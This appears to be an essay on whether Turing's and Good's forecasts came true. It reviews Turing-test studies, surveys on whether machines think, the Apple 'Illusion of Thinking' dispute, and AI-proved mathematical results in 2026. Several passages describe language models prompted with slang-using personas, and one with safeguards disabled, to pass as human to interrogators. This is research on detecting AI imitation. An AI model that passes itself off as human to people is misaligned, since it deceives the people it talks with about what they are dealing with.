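A harsher version of this view is that the models won through superficial tricks, such as slang and spelling mistakes. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks alone can't be enough in a three-party test, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. But if interrogators take typos as a sign of humanity, a machine that makes more typos than the person has an advantage. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen counted 23 verdicts on single exchanges in which a judge took colloquial language as a sign of a human. Two were right, 15 were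 wrong and six were undecided.

Tricks such as slang only work if the model can also follow the conversation and give sensible answers, in character, for five or fifteen minutes. No program at the Loebner contests could do that reliably. When a model can, the slang keeps the interrogator from noticing that its answers are a little too good.

The conversations contained clues that many interrogators missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick the human in 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party study. The original interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right in 89 per cent, and the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, in 78 per cent. The persona made the machines harder for both language models and people to identify. It lowered Opus's accuracy from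 96 to 59 per cent and the interrogators' from 69 to 40. It hardly affected GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, but GPTZero did badly against ELIZA, which Opus identified every time. The best language models may have had an unfair advantage, because they were newer than the machine witnesses and could have seen similar text in training.

A machine can pass because its text is the same as a person's or because the interrogator misses the difference, and here it was mostly the second. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found the same with more than 3,800 people, who read pairs of short written answers instead of holding conversations. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy, and from GPT-5's with about 92 per cent. The newer model's text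 was only slightly closer to human text, but people became much worse at telling them apart. GPT-5 was better than people at telling its own answers from human ones.

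## Tests with other rules: no time limit, mass online play, many tasks

Language models met Turing's 70 per cent figure in experiments with fixed time limits and, in most cases, a carefully chosen persona prompt. Other researchers changed these rules and got very different results. In the most extreme case, interrogators correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

### No time limit

That result comes from *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026), in which Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand tried to follow the instructions in Turing's paper as closely as possible. They first released the study in January 2025 and revised it in August 2026. One of the researchers is Diane Proudfoot, the philosopher who calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass by about 2000.

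They object that earlier tests all limited the time, although Turing set no limit when he described the game, and that none measured how often interrogators are wrong when a man imitates a woman. So they ran both that game and the machine game. After exclusions they had 37 games of each kind, with 185 people who each took part once, in one role. They kept students and staff of computer science and philosophy out of the machine game because Turing had not wanted experts on machines as judges.

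Each interrogator practiced with a dummy chatbot, then sat alone with two laptops, one for each witness. Interrogators could question the witnesses for as long as they liked. They gave their verdict by putting a sticky note marked "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one marked "HUMAN" on the other.

The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. In 37 games, only one interrogator took it for the human, so interrogators were right 97 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 88 to 100. The sample is small, but if interrogators' true success rate were 70 per cent, they would do this well in only about one in 30,000 experiments.

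In the man-woman game, interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43 per cent. The interval runs from 28 to 59 per cent, so the result is compatible with guessing, but not with Jim Gray's unsourced remark that judges of this game are right about 70 per cent of the time. On Copeland's reading, a machine has to match the 43 per cent score, and GPT-4-Turbo failed badly. GPT-4.5 with its persona, which interrogators identified in only 27 per cent of five-minute games, would have passed easily, if a benchmark from one experiment applies to another.

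### Why the results differ

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion as the one in New Zealand. Restrepo Echavarria (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, ran the seven-minute test that critics of the three-party study have cited. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. He concluded that the model failed because interrogators thought its intellectual abilities surpassed those of individual humans. He also put its probability of passing at 0.98 per cent. But that figure is 10/1024, the chance that interrogators guessing at random would be right in exactly nine games out of ten, not the model's chance of passing.

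Ten games are also too few to test Turing's forecast, because interrogators who are right 70 per cent of the time on average would still get nine or more right in about 15 per cent of ten-game tests. In a 2025 reply with the same main title, *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Giunti disputes the conclusion that the model fails. Temtsin and colleagues add that the original paper doesn't make clear whether interrogators talked to both witnesses at once.

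Temtsin's team suspect that short time limits explain the positive results in other studies. Their own machine games lasted 14 minutes on average, and only four of all 74 games ended within five minutes. But interrogators in Jones and Bergen's replication had 15 minutes and still did worse than chance against GPT-5. In the New Zealand data, longer games were not significantly more likely to end in a correct verdict, although the machine games included only one error, which left almost no variation to analyse.

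The Finnish test had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen report that games lasted 30 to 100 minutes and that judges did about as well as if they had guessed. But everyone played judge and witness at the same time, and the median judge asked five questions. With the answers, that makes ten messages per conversation, compared with roughly eight in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and 22 in their fifteen-minute ones. The number of exchanges is probably a better measure of how thorough an interrogation is than the number of minutes, and by that measure a typical Finnish game was short.

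| Experiment | Machine | Character it played | Time per game | Correct-identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | student who writes formally | no limit (average 14 min) | 97% |
| Restrepo Echavarria | ChatGPT-4 | not known | 7 min | 90% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o | none | 5 min | about 79% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | casual Finn, written by the model | no limit (30 to 100 min) | 52% of decided games |
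| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 | introverted young person who uses slang | 15 min | 41% |

The results vary fairly consistently with the persona the model was given, but not with the time allowed. The New Zealand team told GPT-4-Turbo that it was a student at the University of Canterbury and should answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", seldom ask a question back, and make frequent grammatical errors. The prompts that succeeded in other tests specified slang and a casual manner. The New Zealand team chose its model after a short trial, partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4, and does not describe any search for a better prompt.

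Changing only the prompt can greatly change how often people judge a model to be human. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had undergraduates read transcripts of two-party games. The readers judged GPT-4o to be human 30 per cent of the time with a minimal prompt, 64 per cent with a prompt that made it sarcastic and moody, and 84 per cent with one that made it write informally and misspell words.

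The speed of its replies may also have given GPT-4-Turbo away. Its prompt included the instruction "make a time delay before an answer", but a language model cannot delay its reply on instruction. Jones and Bergen used separate software to hold messages back, and Temtsin's team mention none. If the model's two sentences arrived within seconds while the human witness was still typing, interrogators could have identified it almost without reading them. The team asked interrogators to explain their verdicts but did not report the explanations, so this is hard to check. In Finland the judge saw both answers at the same time, so speed could not have helped.

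Attention is another likely cause. The New Zealand interrogators came to a laboratory, rehearsed, and played one game. Some of the online participants were probably careless, and the worst-case correction based on ELIZA's score would raise the correct-identification rate for GPT-4o to roughly 100 per cent, so an attentive interrogator might identify a model with no good disguise nearly every time, as in New Zealand. But carelessness does not explain the success of the models with personas.

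The prompt is probably the main reason for the result, followed by attention, reply speed and the use of an older model. The experiment shows only that GPT-4-Turbo could not pass when set up this way. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that the result may generalise to other language models, but that is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 results they cite. Repeating their protocol with a recent model, a casual persona and delayed replies would settle most of these questions.

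### Ten million two-minute chats

The largest imitation game so far was "Human or Not?", which the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched online in April 2023. A player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a chatbot and then guessed which it was. The Jerusalem Post reported more than 1.5 million players and more than ten million conversations.

In the first two million conversations, players correctly identified 73 per cent of the humans they met and, according to Temtsin and colleagues, 60 per cent of the chatbots. Weighted equally, these figures give a correct-identification rate of about 67 per cent, just within Turing's limit. The first controlled study to meet that limit came a year later.

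With a million verdicts on chatbots, a figure like 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point. The thirty games at the Royal Society left an interval more than thirty points wide. A large test also shows what people try when nobody instructs them. AI21 Labs found that some players asked about current events, such as a recent speech by President Biden, because they assumed a model's knowledge stops at some date. This worked less well than they expected because most of the models had internet access. Others asked about the meaning of life or whether their partner believed in God. One of the most popular messages was a French catchphrase from TikTok.

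These figures are very precise, but they may not measure what Turing's test would. People played for fun, from wherever they liked, and their human partners were also players trying to judge whom they were talking to. Some people pretended to be chatbots, which made humans harder to recognise and lowered the 73 per cent figure, whereas Turing's human witness is supposed to help the interrogator. The 60 per cent figure is an average over several chatbots, so the best of them may have done a good deal better. The conversations also lasted only two minutes, less than half the time Turing specified.

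### Conversation and vision

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues used many tasks instead of one in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems and had 1,916 human judges carry out 72,191 tests. In most tests, a judge saw a single answer or conversation and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. The researchers' preprint of September 2025, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results task by task.

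| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Captions for images | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The judges in the conversation test asked no questions, so its result isn't directly comparable with Turing's figure, which it appears to meet easily. They read finished chats of up to 24 messages on set topics such as sport and films, in which neither speaker was trying to find out whether the other was a machine. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, was one of the most successful imitators. In conversations between two machines, judges took it for a human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they correctly identified the speakers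 in conversations between two people.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version, in which a judge questioned one person and one machine through a phone app. The judges correctly identified the machine, GPT-3.5-Turbo, every time, even when the human witnesses tried to pass for machines. The model sometimes replied that it was an AI program and couldn't discuss politics. The researchers then ran 188 more trials with a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 that had its safeguards disabled. Judges made some mistakes in these trials, but fewer as the number of exchanges increased.

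The difference between 57 and 100 per cent may be due less to the judges' passivity than to the fact that nobody in Zhang's set chats was trying to catch a machine. Rathi and colleagues compared live interrogators with people who only read transcripts of real interrogations, drawing both groups from the same student population. The interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent, a gap that could be chance. Readers may therefore lose little by not being there, provided that somebody in the conversation was trying to catch a machine.

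The vision results have no bearing on Turing's forecast, which was about typed conversation, and some of them reflect the judges' limits more than the machines' abilities. Few people know what human eye movements look like, and when the researchers laid the same eye movements over different images, judges did no better than chance. In the colour task, a simple calculation of the image's average colour fooled judges 34 per cent of the time. That is above the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast, but the two figures are not comparable, and the same is true of the more impressive systems' scores.

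### Machines as judges

Zhang and colleagues also trained simple statistical classifiers as judges, using thousands of labelled examples. Judging one sentence at a time, a classifier recognised 65 per cent of the human sentences and 67 per cent of the machine ones. People who had read the whole conversation, but had no labelled examples to learn from, averaged 57 per cent.

Chatbots without such training have mostly done badly. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate than people on the transcripts in *Judging the Judges*. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported in October that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. This may be due to poor judging rather than the good imitation described in the headline, because a judge that calls everybody human will catch no machines, however clumsy they are.

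There is some evidence for that explanation. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) placed people and language models in short group discussions. The people were fairly good at identifying the models, while the models tended to judge everyone to be human. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found the same bias in one of nine AI judges of spoken dialogue, which correctly identified 82 per cent of conversations between humans but only 15 per cent of those between a human and a machine. The nine judges averaged 45 per cent overall, compared with 73 per cent for people.

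A judge who must choose between two witnesses can't call both human. This is probably one reason AI judges did much better on the paired transcripts of Hager and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.6 easily beat the original interrogators. The rule alone doesn't make a judge accurate, since GPT-3.5 scored 40 per cent on the same pairs and GPT-4 only 48. Turing's forecast, however, was about human interrogators.

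### Longer conversations and expert judges

Longer conversations seem to help people who can make use of them. In Zhang's live test, accuracy rose with the number of exchanges, but people who read conversations of 48 messages did only slightly better than those who read 24. Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between length and accuracy, and human verdicts were near chance at most lengths. Their longest conversations were few and involved different machines, so the study could have missed a modest effect at those lengths.

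The evidence on expertise is also mixed. On the 2023 website, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, but this link did not reappear in the later three-party games. Rathi's readers showed no such link either. Those studies asked people to rate their own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues instead recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones.

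Knowing what models are bad at may help judges more than general familiarity with them. In the Finnish test, judges were right more often than wrong when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, though only 24 of the 178 rounds of questioning did this. Expertise in the topic can also help. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

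Long exposure to bots without questioning them does not guarantee that people can identify them. In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, people discussed politics for four days at a time on a social network that included AI bots, then had to say which accounts were bots. They were wrong 58 per cent of the time. Whether that is worse than guessing depends on what share of the accounts were bots.

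Nobody has yet published a large test in which skilled interrogators question a current model for an hour or more. Long interviews are part of a well-known bet from 2002, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil wagered $20,000 against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity. Under the rules, three judges each interview a computer and three people by text for two hours per candidate, a total of 24 hours of conversation. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

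With only three judges, luck would strongly affect the result. If judges recognised real people as human 70 per cent of the time, as in some of the two-party experiments, a perfect imitator would convince at least two of the three in only 78 per cent of attempts (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and would still have to meet the ranking requirement. The bet is open until 2029. The successes so far do not settle it, because in a fifteen-minute game split between two witnesses, the machine is questioned for only a small fraction of the two hours the bet requires.

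### Which results count for the 1950 forecast

Other things being equal, a longer test is harder for the machine, so a model that passes at fifteen minutes would very probably have passed at five. Interrogators took fourteen minutes on average to catch GPT-4-Turbo, which might or might not have passed a five-minute test. The same reasoning applies to expert judges, who also make the test harder. A two-minute chat is easier, so a chatbot that fails one would be unlikely to do better in five minutes, but one that succeeds has shown less than Turing predicted.

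Turing forecast only that such a program would be possible, so one machine that plays well enough under fair conditions fulfils the forecast, even if many badly disguised ones fail. The New Zealand experiment therefore does not overturn the five-minute successes of 2024 and 2025. It is evidence against the stronger claim that language models in general pass Turing's test, and it is the only one of these experiments that measured the man-woman standard directly.

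Nobody questions a hidden machine and a hidden person by typing in the tests that involve reading finished conversations, sorting accounts on a social network, telling voices apart or judging eye movements, so these tests differ from the one in Turing's 1950 forecast. The Kurzweil–Kapor test does have that form, but it allows two hours per candidate, which makes it closer to what Turing had in mind in 1952, when he said machines would need at least a hundred years. If Kurzweil wins, the 1952 forecast will look much too cautious, but the verdict on the 1950 forecast will not change.

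## Surveys and usage: do people now say that machines think?

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed enough that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The imitation game cannot test this, so the evidence must come from what people say about machines and how others respond.

Turing's forecast requires both that people ordinarily say machines think and that someone who means it literally can expect no objection. The first can be true without the second, because people can use a phrase every day and still dispute it when someone means it literally.

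Turing called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to find out what "think" means and whether machines do it. But his forecast was about what people would say and believe, so a poll can be evidence for or against it, even though it can't show whether machines think. Polls are weaker evidence about whether someone who says that machines think would be contradicted, because people who disagree in a private survey may say nothing in conversation.

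### Around 2000

There seems to be no poll from about 2000 on whether computers think, so any judgment of Turing's date has to rest on indirect evidence. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an Australian study, cites North American research from 1970 in which people saw computers as either "beneficial tools of mankind" or "awesome thinking machines". The second phrase may be the researchers' own, but it suggests that part of the public accepted the idea of a thinking machine thirty years before Turing's date.

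In 2000, an educated person who said that computers think could still expect to hear the Chinese room argument, one of the best-known in the philosophy of mind. The philosopher John Searle had published it in 1980. It describes a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that his written replies pass for a Chinese speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands nothing, and that a computer running a program doesn't either. The machines of the day were also unconvincing, and judges at Dartmouth that year correctly told them from people 91 per cent of the time. Turing's second forecast therefore very probably failed by its date, although nobody measured opinion directly.

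### What the public says now

YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports the most direct recent evidence, a July 2026 poll of 1,110 US adult citizens. When asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, 33 per cent said better, 29 per cent said worse and 25 per cent said about the same, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

| Compared with | AI is better | AI is worse |
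|---|---|---|
| The average college professor, at thinking | 30% | 29% |
| Donald Trump, at thinking | 52% | 19% |
| Joe Biden, at thinking | 51% | 17% |
| The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, at thinking | 23% | 27% |
| People, on questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| People, on questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| People, on questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

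Respondents also compared AI with themselves, and more of them said that it thinks better than they do than said the opposite.

The main question assumes that AI thinks, and none of the three answers lets a respondent deny it. But 58 per cent rated AI's thinking as equal to the average person's or better, which would be a strange answer from someone who believes that AI doesn't think. Such a person should say that AI is worse at thinking than everybody, and only 17 per cent said it was worse than Biden. The true share of people who deny that AI thinks could be higher, because some may have declined to answer and others may have chosen their answer to insult a president.

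Even a minority of that size makes contradiction likely in company. If 17 per cent of people would object, and a speaker has n listeners whose views are independent, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.83ⁿ,

which is about 53 per cent for four listeners and 98 per cent for twenty. Most people who disagree keep quiet, so these figures are too high. They do show why someone might say that machines think over dinner without expecting an argument, but not in a lecture.

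YouGov's respondents may not all have been thinking of chatbots. In a February survey reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent. Another 6 per cent mentioned generative AI or language models, and 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, asked specifically about language models and let people reject the idea that these models have minds. In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computing rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, on a seven-point scale. The researchers then used factor analysis to group capacities that the same people tended to rate high or low. The cognitive group averaged 4.60,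 a little above the midpoint of 4, the emotional group 1.75 and the physiological group 1.12.

"Reasoning about things" fell in the cognitive group, along with "doing computations" and "having intelligence". "Having thoughts" fell in the emotional group, along with "having free will" and "being self-aware". These are averages for whole groups, so a single item could differ, but the grouping suggests that the verb "think" covers two ideas that people distinguish. They are fairly willing to say that a language model reasons, but much less willing to credit it with the inner life they associate with having thoughts.

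These opinions also change easily. Three-quarters of the participants had first watched a video about language models that lasted less than five minutes. Those whose video presented the models as companions rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.00 on average, against 4.47 among everyone else, and their emotional capacities at 2.15, against 1.62. Turing expected words and opinion to change together, and here describing the models differently changed opinion by about half a point. The researchers found the effect again with 604 new participants in August 2025.

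### Consciousness is another question

Surveys about consciousness, which people sometimes quote as if they were about thinking, give much lower figures. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives and feels things. The median researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that AI systems already had it, and the median member of the public gave 5 per cent. The means were higher, at 12 and 16 per cent, because a minority gave much larger figures. For 2100, the medians were 70 and 60 per cent.

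The wording makes a large difference here too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users did so more than others. That finding conflicts less with a median of 5 per cent than it seems to, because "some degree" can be very small.

A person can consistently say that a chatbot thinks but feels nothing. AI researchers seem more comfortable with this view than the public does. Dreksler and colleagues also asked which kinds of work AI could do at a human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but there was no task on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. So some members of the public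 who deny that a machine thinks may mean that it isn't conscious.

There appears to be no 2025 or 2026 survey of specialists on whether chatbots think, understand or reason. Specialists' publications are less representative of their opinions than a survey would be, but they are good evidence of whether specialists contradict one another.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), whose title contradicts the claim that machines think. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ −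 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

The reasoning models did no better than ordinary versions of the same models on easy puzzles, but did better on medium ones. On puzzles beyond a certain size, both scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet it went wrong after about four moves of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. The researchers concluded that the models lack reasoning ability that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

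Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen blamed the design of the experiment. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across, and the models scored zero for failing to solve them. Answers to the Tower of Hanoi could also exceed the permitted length. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were too few trials for reliable statistics.

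The length limit explains failures only on the largest puzzles. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens (words or parts of words). A puzzle with 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, which is about five times the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed. A puzzle with eight disks needs 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is only 4 per cent of the allowance. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well below the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. At least one model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

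In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than twelve disks but kept their conclusions. They pointed out that the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, which is hard to explain as a decision to save space. They also rejected programs as evidence, arguing that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data and that using a tool is not the same as understanding a problem. They cited the Chinese room in support.

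A replication partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. But when they restricted River Crossing to puzzles that have a solution, the model could get 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

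By then the disagreement was mainly about what counts as reasoning, not about the facts. The models could state the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and write a program for it, but they made mistakes when they carried it out at length. Lawsen treats the program as proof that the reasoning is intact, while the Apple team treats reliable execution as part of reasoning. Plenty of people who understand the puzzle would also slip somewhere in 255 moves, and nobody would conclude that they can't think, but a careful person with the procedure on paper would probably get past move 40. Testing models on more puzzles of this kind won't settle whether reasoning includes reliable execution.

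The reaction outside the laboratories is more directly relevant to Turing's forecast. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe a sharp split, with critics treating the Apple results as proof that the models are mere "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine text without understanding it. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the story. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* called the comparison with human thinking "far from settled". In 2025, then, anyone who publicly claimed or denied that these machines think could expect to be contradicted.

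*LEAD* (2026) later took up the technical side of the dispute. It reuses the Tower of Hanoi and the Apple team's checkers puzzle, with the best strategy supplied in the prompt, to find out where long solutions go wrong. It separates errors in choosing a move from errors in working out the resulting position, and treats both as faults that a better method of execution might reduce.

The argument over the word "think" has changed much less. In August 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models* listed both "LLMs think like humans" and the opposite view, "LLMs do not understand anything", as misconceptions. It proposed asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind, much as Turing had replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game.

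The way people talk about machines has changed more than their opinion of whether machines think. Google put "Thinking" in the name of a model, and even Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" refers to "thinking models" and reports counts of "thinking tokens". "Thinking" has become a technical term for the working a model writes out, and anyone can use it without dispute, just as they can use "memory" for storage. Turing also predicted a change in educated opinion, and that part of his forecast remains unfulfilled in 2026.

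## AI's record up to 2026 against Good's definition

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He gave no test for this, so checking his forecast requires turning the definition into conditions that can be compared with evidence. It does not require settling whether machines think, which educated people still dispute.

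A machine that only matches the best mathematicians, or is slightly better than them, does not "far surpass" them. Good did not say how far ahead a machine must be, but it would clearly be far enough ahead if it succeeded where the best people had tried for a long time and failed, or did in days what would take them years.

Good's phrase "any man however clever" sets the standard at the best specialist in each field. Solving a famous open problem is unusually good evidence of meeting that standard, because the whole profession, including its cleverest member, had failed to solve it.

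"All the intellectual activities" is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose there were 100 such activities, and a machine had a 99 per cent chance of far surpassing people at each. If the chances were independent, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of far surpassing them at all 100. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but every extra activity still makes the condition harder to meet. No number of successes can prove that a machine meets it, because one clear failure would show that it does not.

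Good's definition also refers to a single machine, so separate programs that are each unbeatable at one thing are not an ultraintelligent machine unless somebody connects them. He would have allowed this, since he expected his machine to control an ordinary computer and an information-retrieval system.

### The end of 2000

When Good's deadline passed, machines were far ahead of people at arithmetic and at searching through records. They had also overtaken the best players at a few board games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world chess champion, and the program Logistello beat the world Othello champion in all six of their games. Go programs were still weak. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, beat one of the leading programs after giving it an enormous handicap of 29 stones.

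The most impressive intellectual feat by a machine in that period was probably the 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians, including the logician Alfred Tarski, had failed to solve since the 1930s. EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found the proof by deriving one equation after another from a few axioms until it reached the one it needed. It did better than some very clever people on that problem, but like Deep Blue, which could only play chess, it was limited to one kind of task.

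In 2000, no machine could write a passable essay on an assigned subject or learn a new field from a textbook. That year's contest at Dartmouth showed that none had the high linguistic ability Good had expected. Even an average school student could have beaten any computer at most intellectual tasks. Good's forecast had therefore failed by its date, which puts his Brier score above 0.25. It missed by a much wider margin than Turing's.

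### Three old problems

The case that a machine has met Good's definition is strongest in mathematics, where AI settled several famous questions in the autumn of 2026.

The oldest was the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood series, all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on one line in the plane of complex numbers. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a simple estimate, and many other results in number theory follow.

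On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies that the proof is correct. Volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed with two separate tools that it proves the right statement, and run it through several independent checkers.

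The second result, in October, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999 and holds that every method of solving a problem called 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed number above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which needs at least one of three named switches to be in the right position.

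OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October that the hypothesis was false. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new method takes roughly

2^( n × log log n / √(log n) )

steps, ignoring constants. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so in the end it drops below any fixed c. It shrinks very slowly. Using logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million switches and still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards.

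On 23 November both companies released proofs of the third result, VP ≠ VNP. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers are sums of the same products, except that half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that this difference makes the permanent vastly harder to calculate. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant of an n-by-n table is at most a fixed power of n, but he conjectured that no fixed power is enough for the permanent.

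Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, while OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), and because the exponent grows with n, the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the minimum number needed is still unknown.

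### Who did the work

People contributed very different amounts to these results, and this matters because Good's definition is about the machine alone.

Alpöge worked with Claude for months. He had found a promising combination of ideas in a simpler problem and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. By his own account, Claude then far outpaced him. It is hard to judge how much he was needed. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude failed, though it improved a related result and recommended that a human number theorist check that result. The later success shows what an expert and a machine can do together, but it is weaker evidence of what the machine can do alone.

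The other two results are better evidence. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, or roughly ten million words. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that, according to Anthropic, Claude found the proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

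Claude also did nearly all the work in an earlier project that involved no new theorem. Andrew Wiles had completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic had a team of Claude agents translate the theorem's proof into Lean. Within eleven days, the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's versions and proved them.

| Project | What Claude did | What people did |
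|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | much of the technical argument; the Lean version, with Alpöge | chose the approach and guided the work for months |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | found the core method | helped to improve the presentation |
| VP ≠ VNP | found the proof, wrote the paper and the Lean version | no contribution to the proof reported |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | wrote and proved all the intermediate steps | wrote the one-line goal, commented on priorities, gave encouragement |

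People built and ran the model even in the second and third rows. Under Good's definition, that does not count against the machine any more than having parents and teachers counts against a human genius.

### Proving and explaining

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *Every call* of "newly superhuman AI mathematicians". The description is fair for proving theorems. Everyone who worked on the subject knew about Valiant's conjecture, which had been open for more than four decades. A machine that settles it without help has done something that no human, however clever, had managed.

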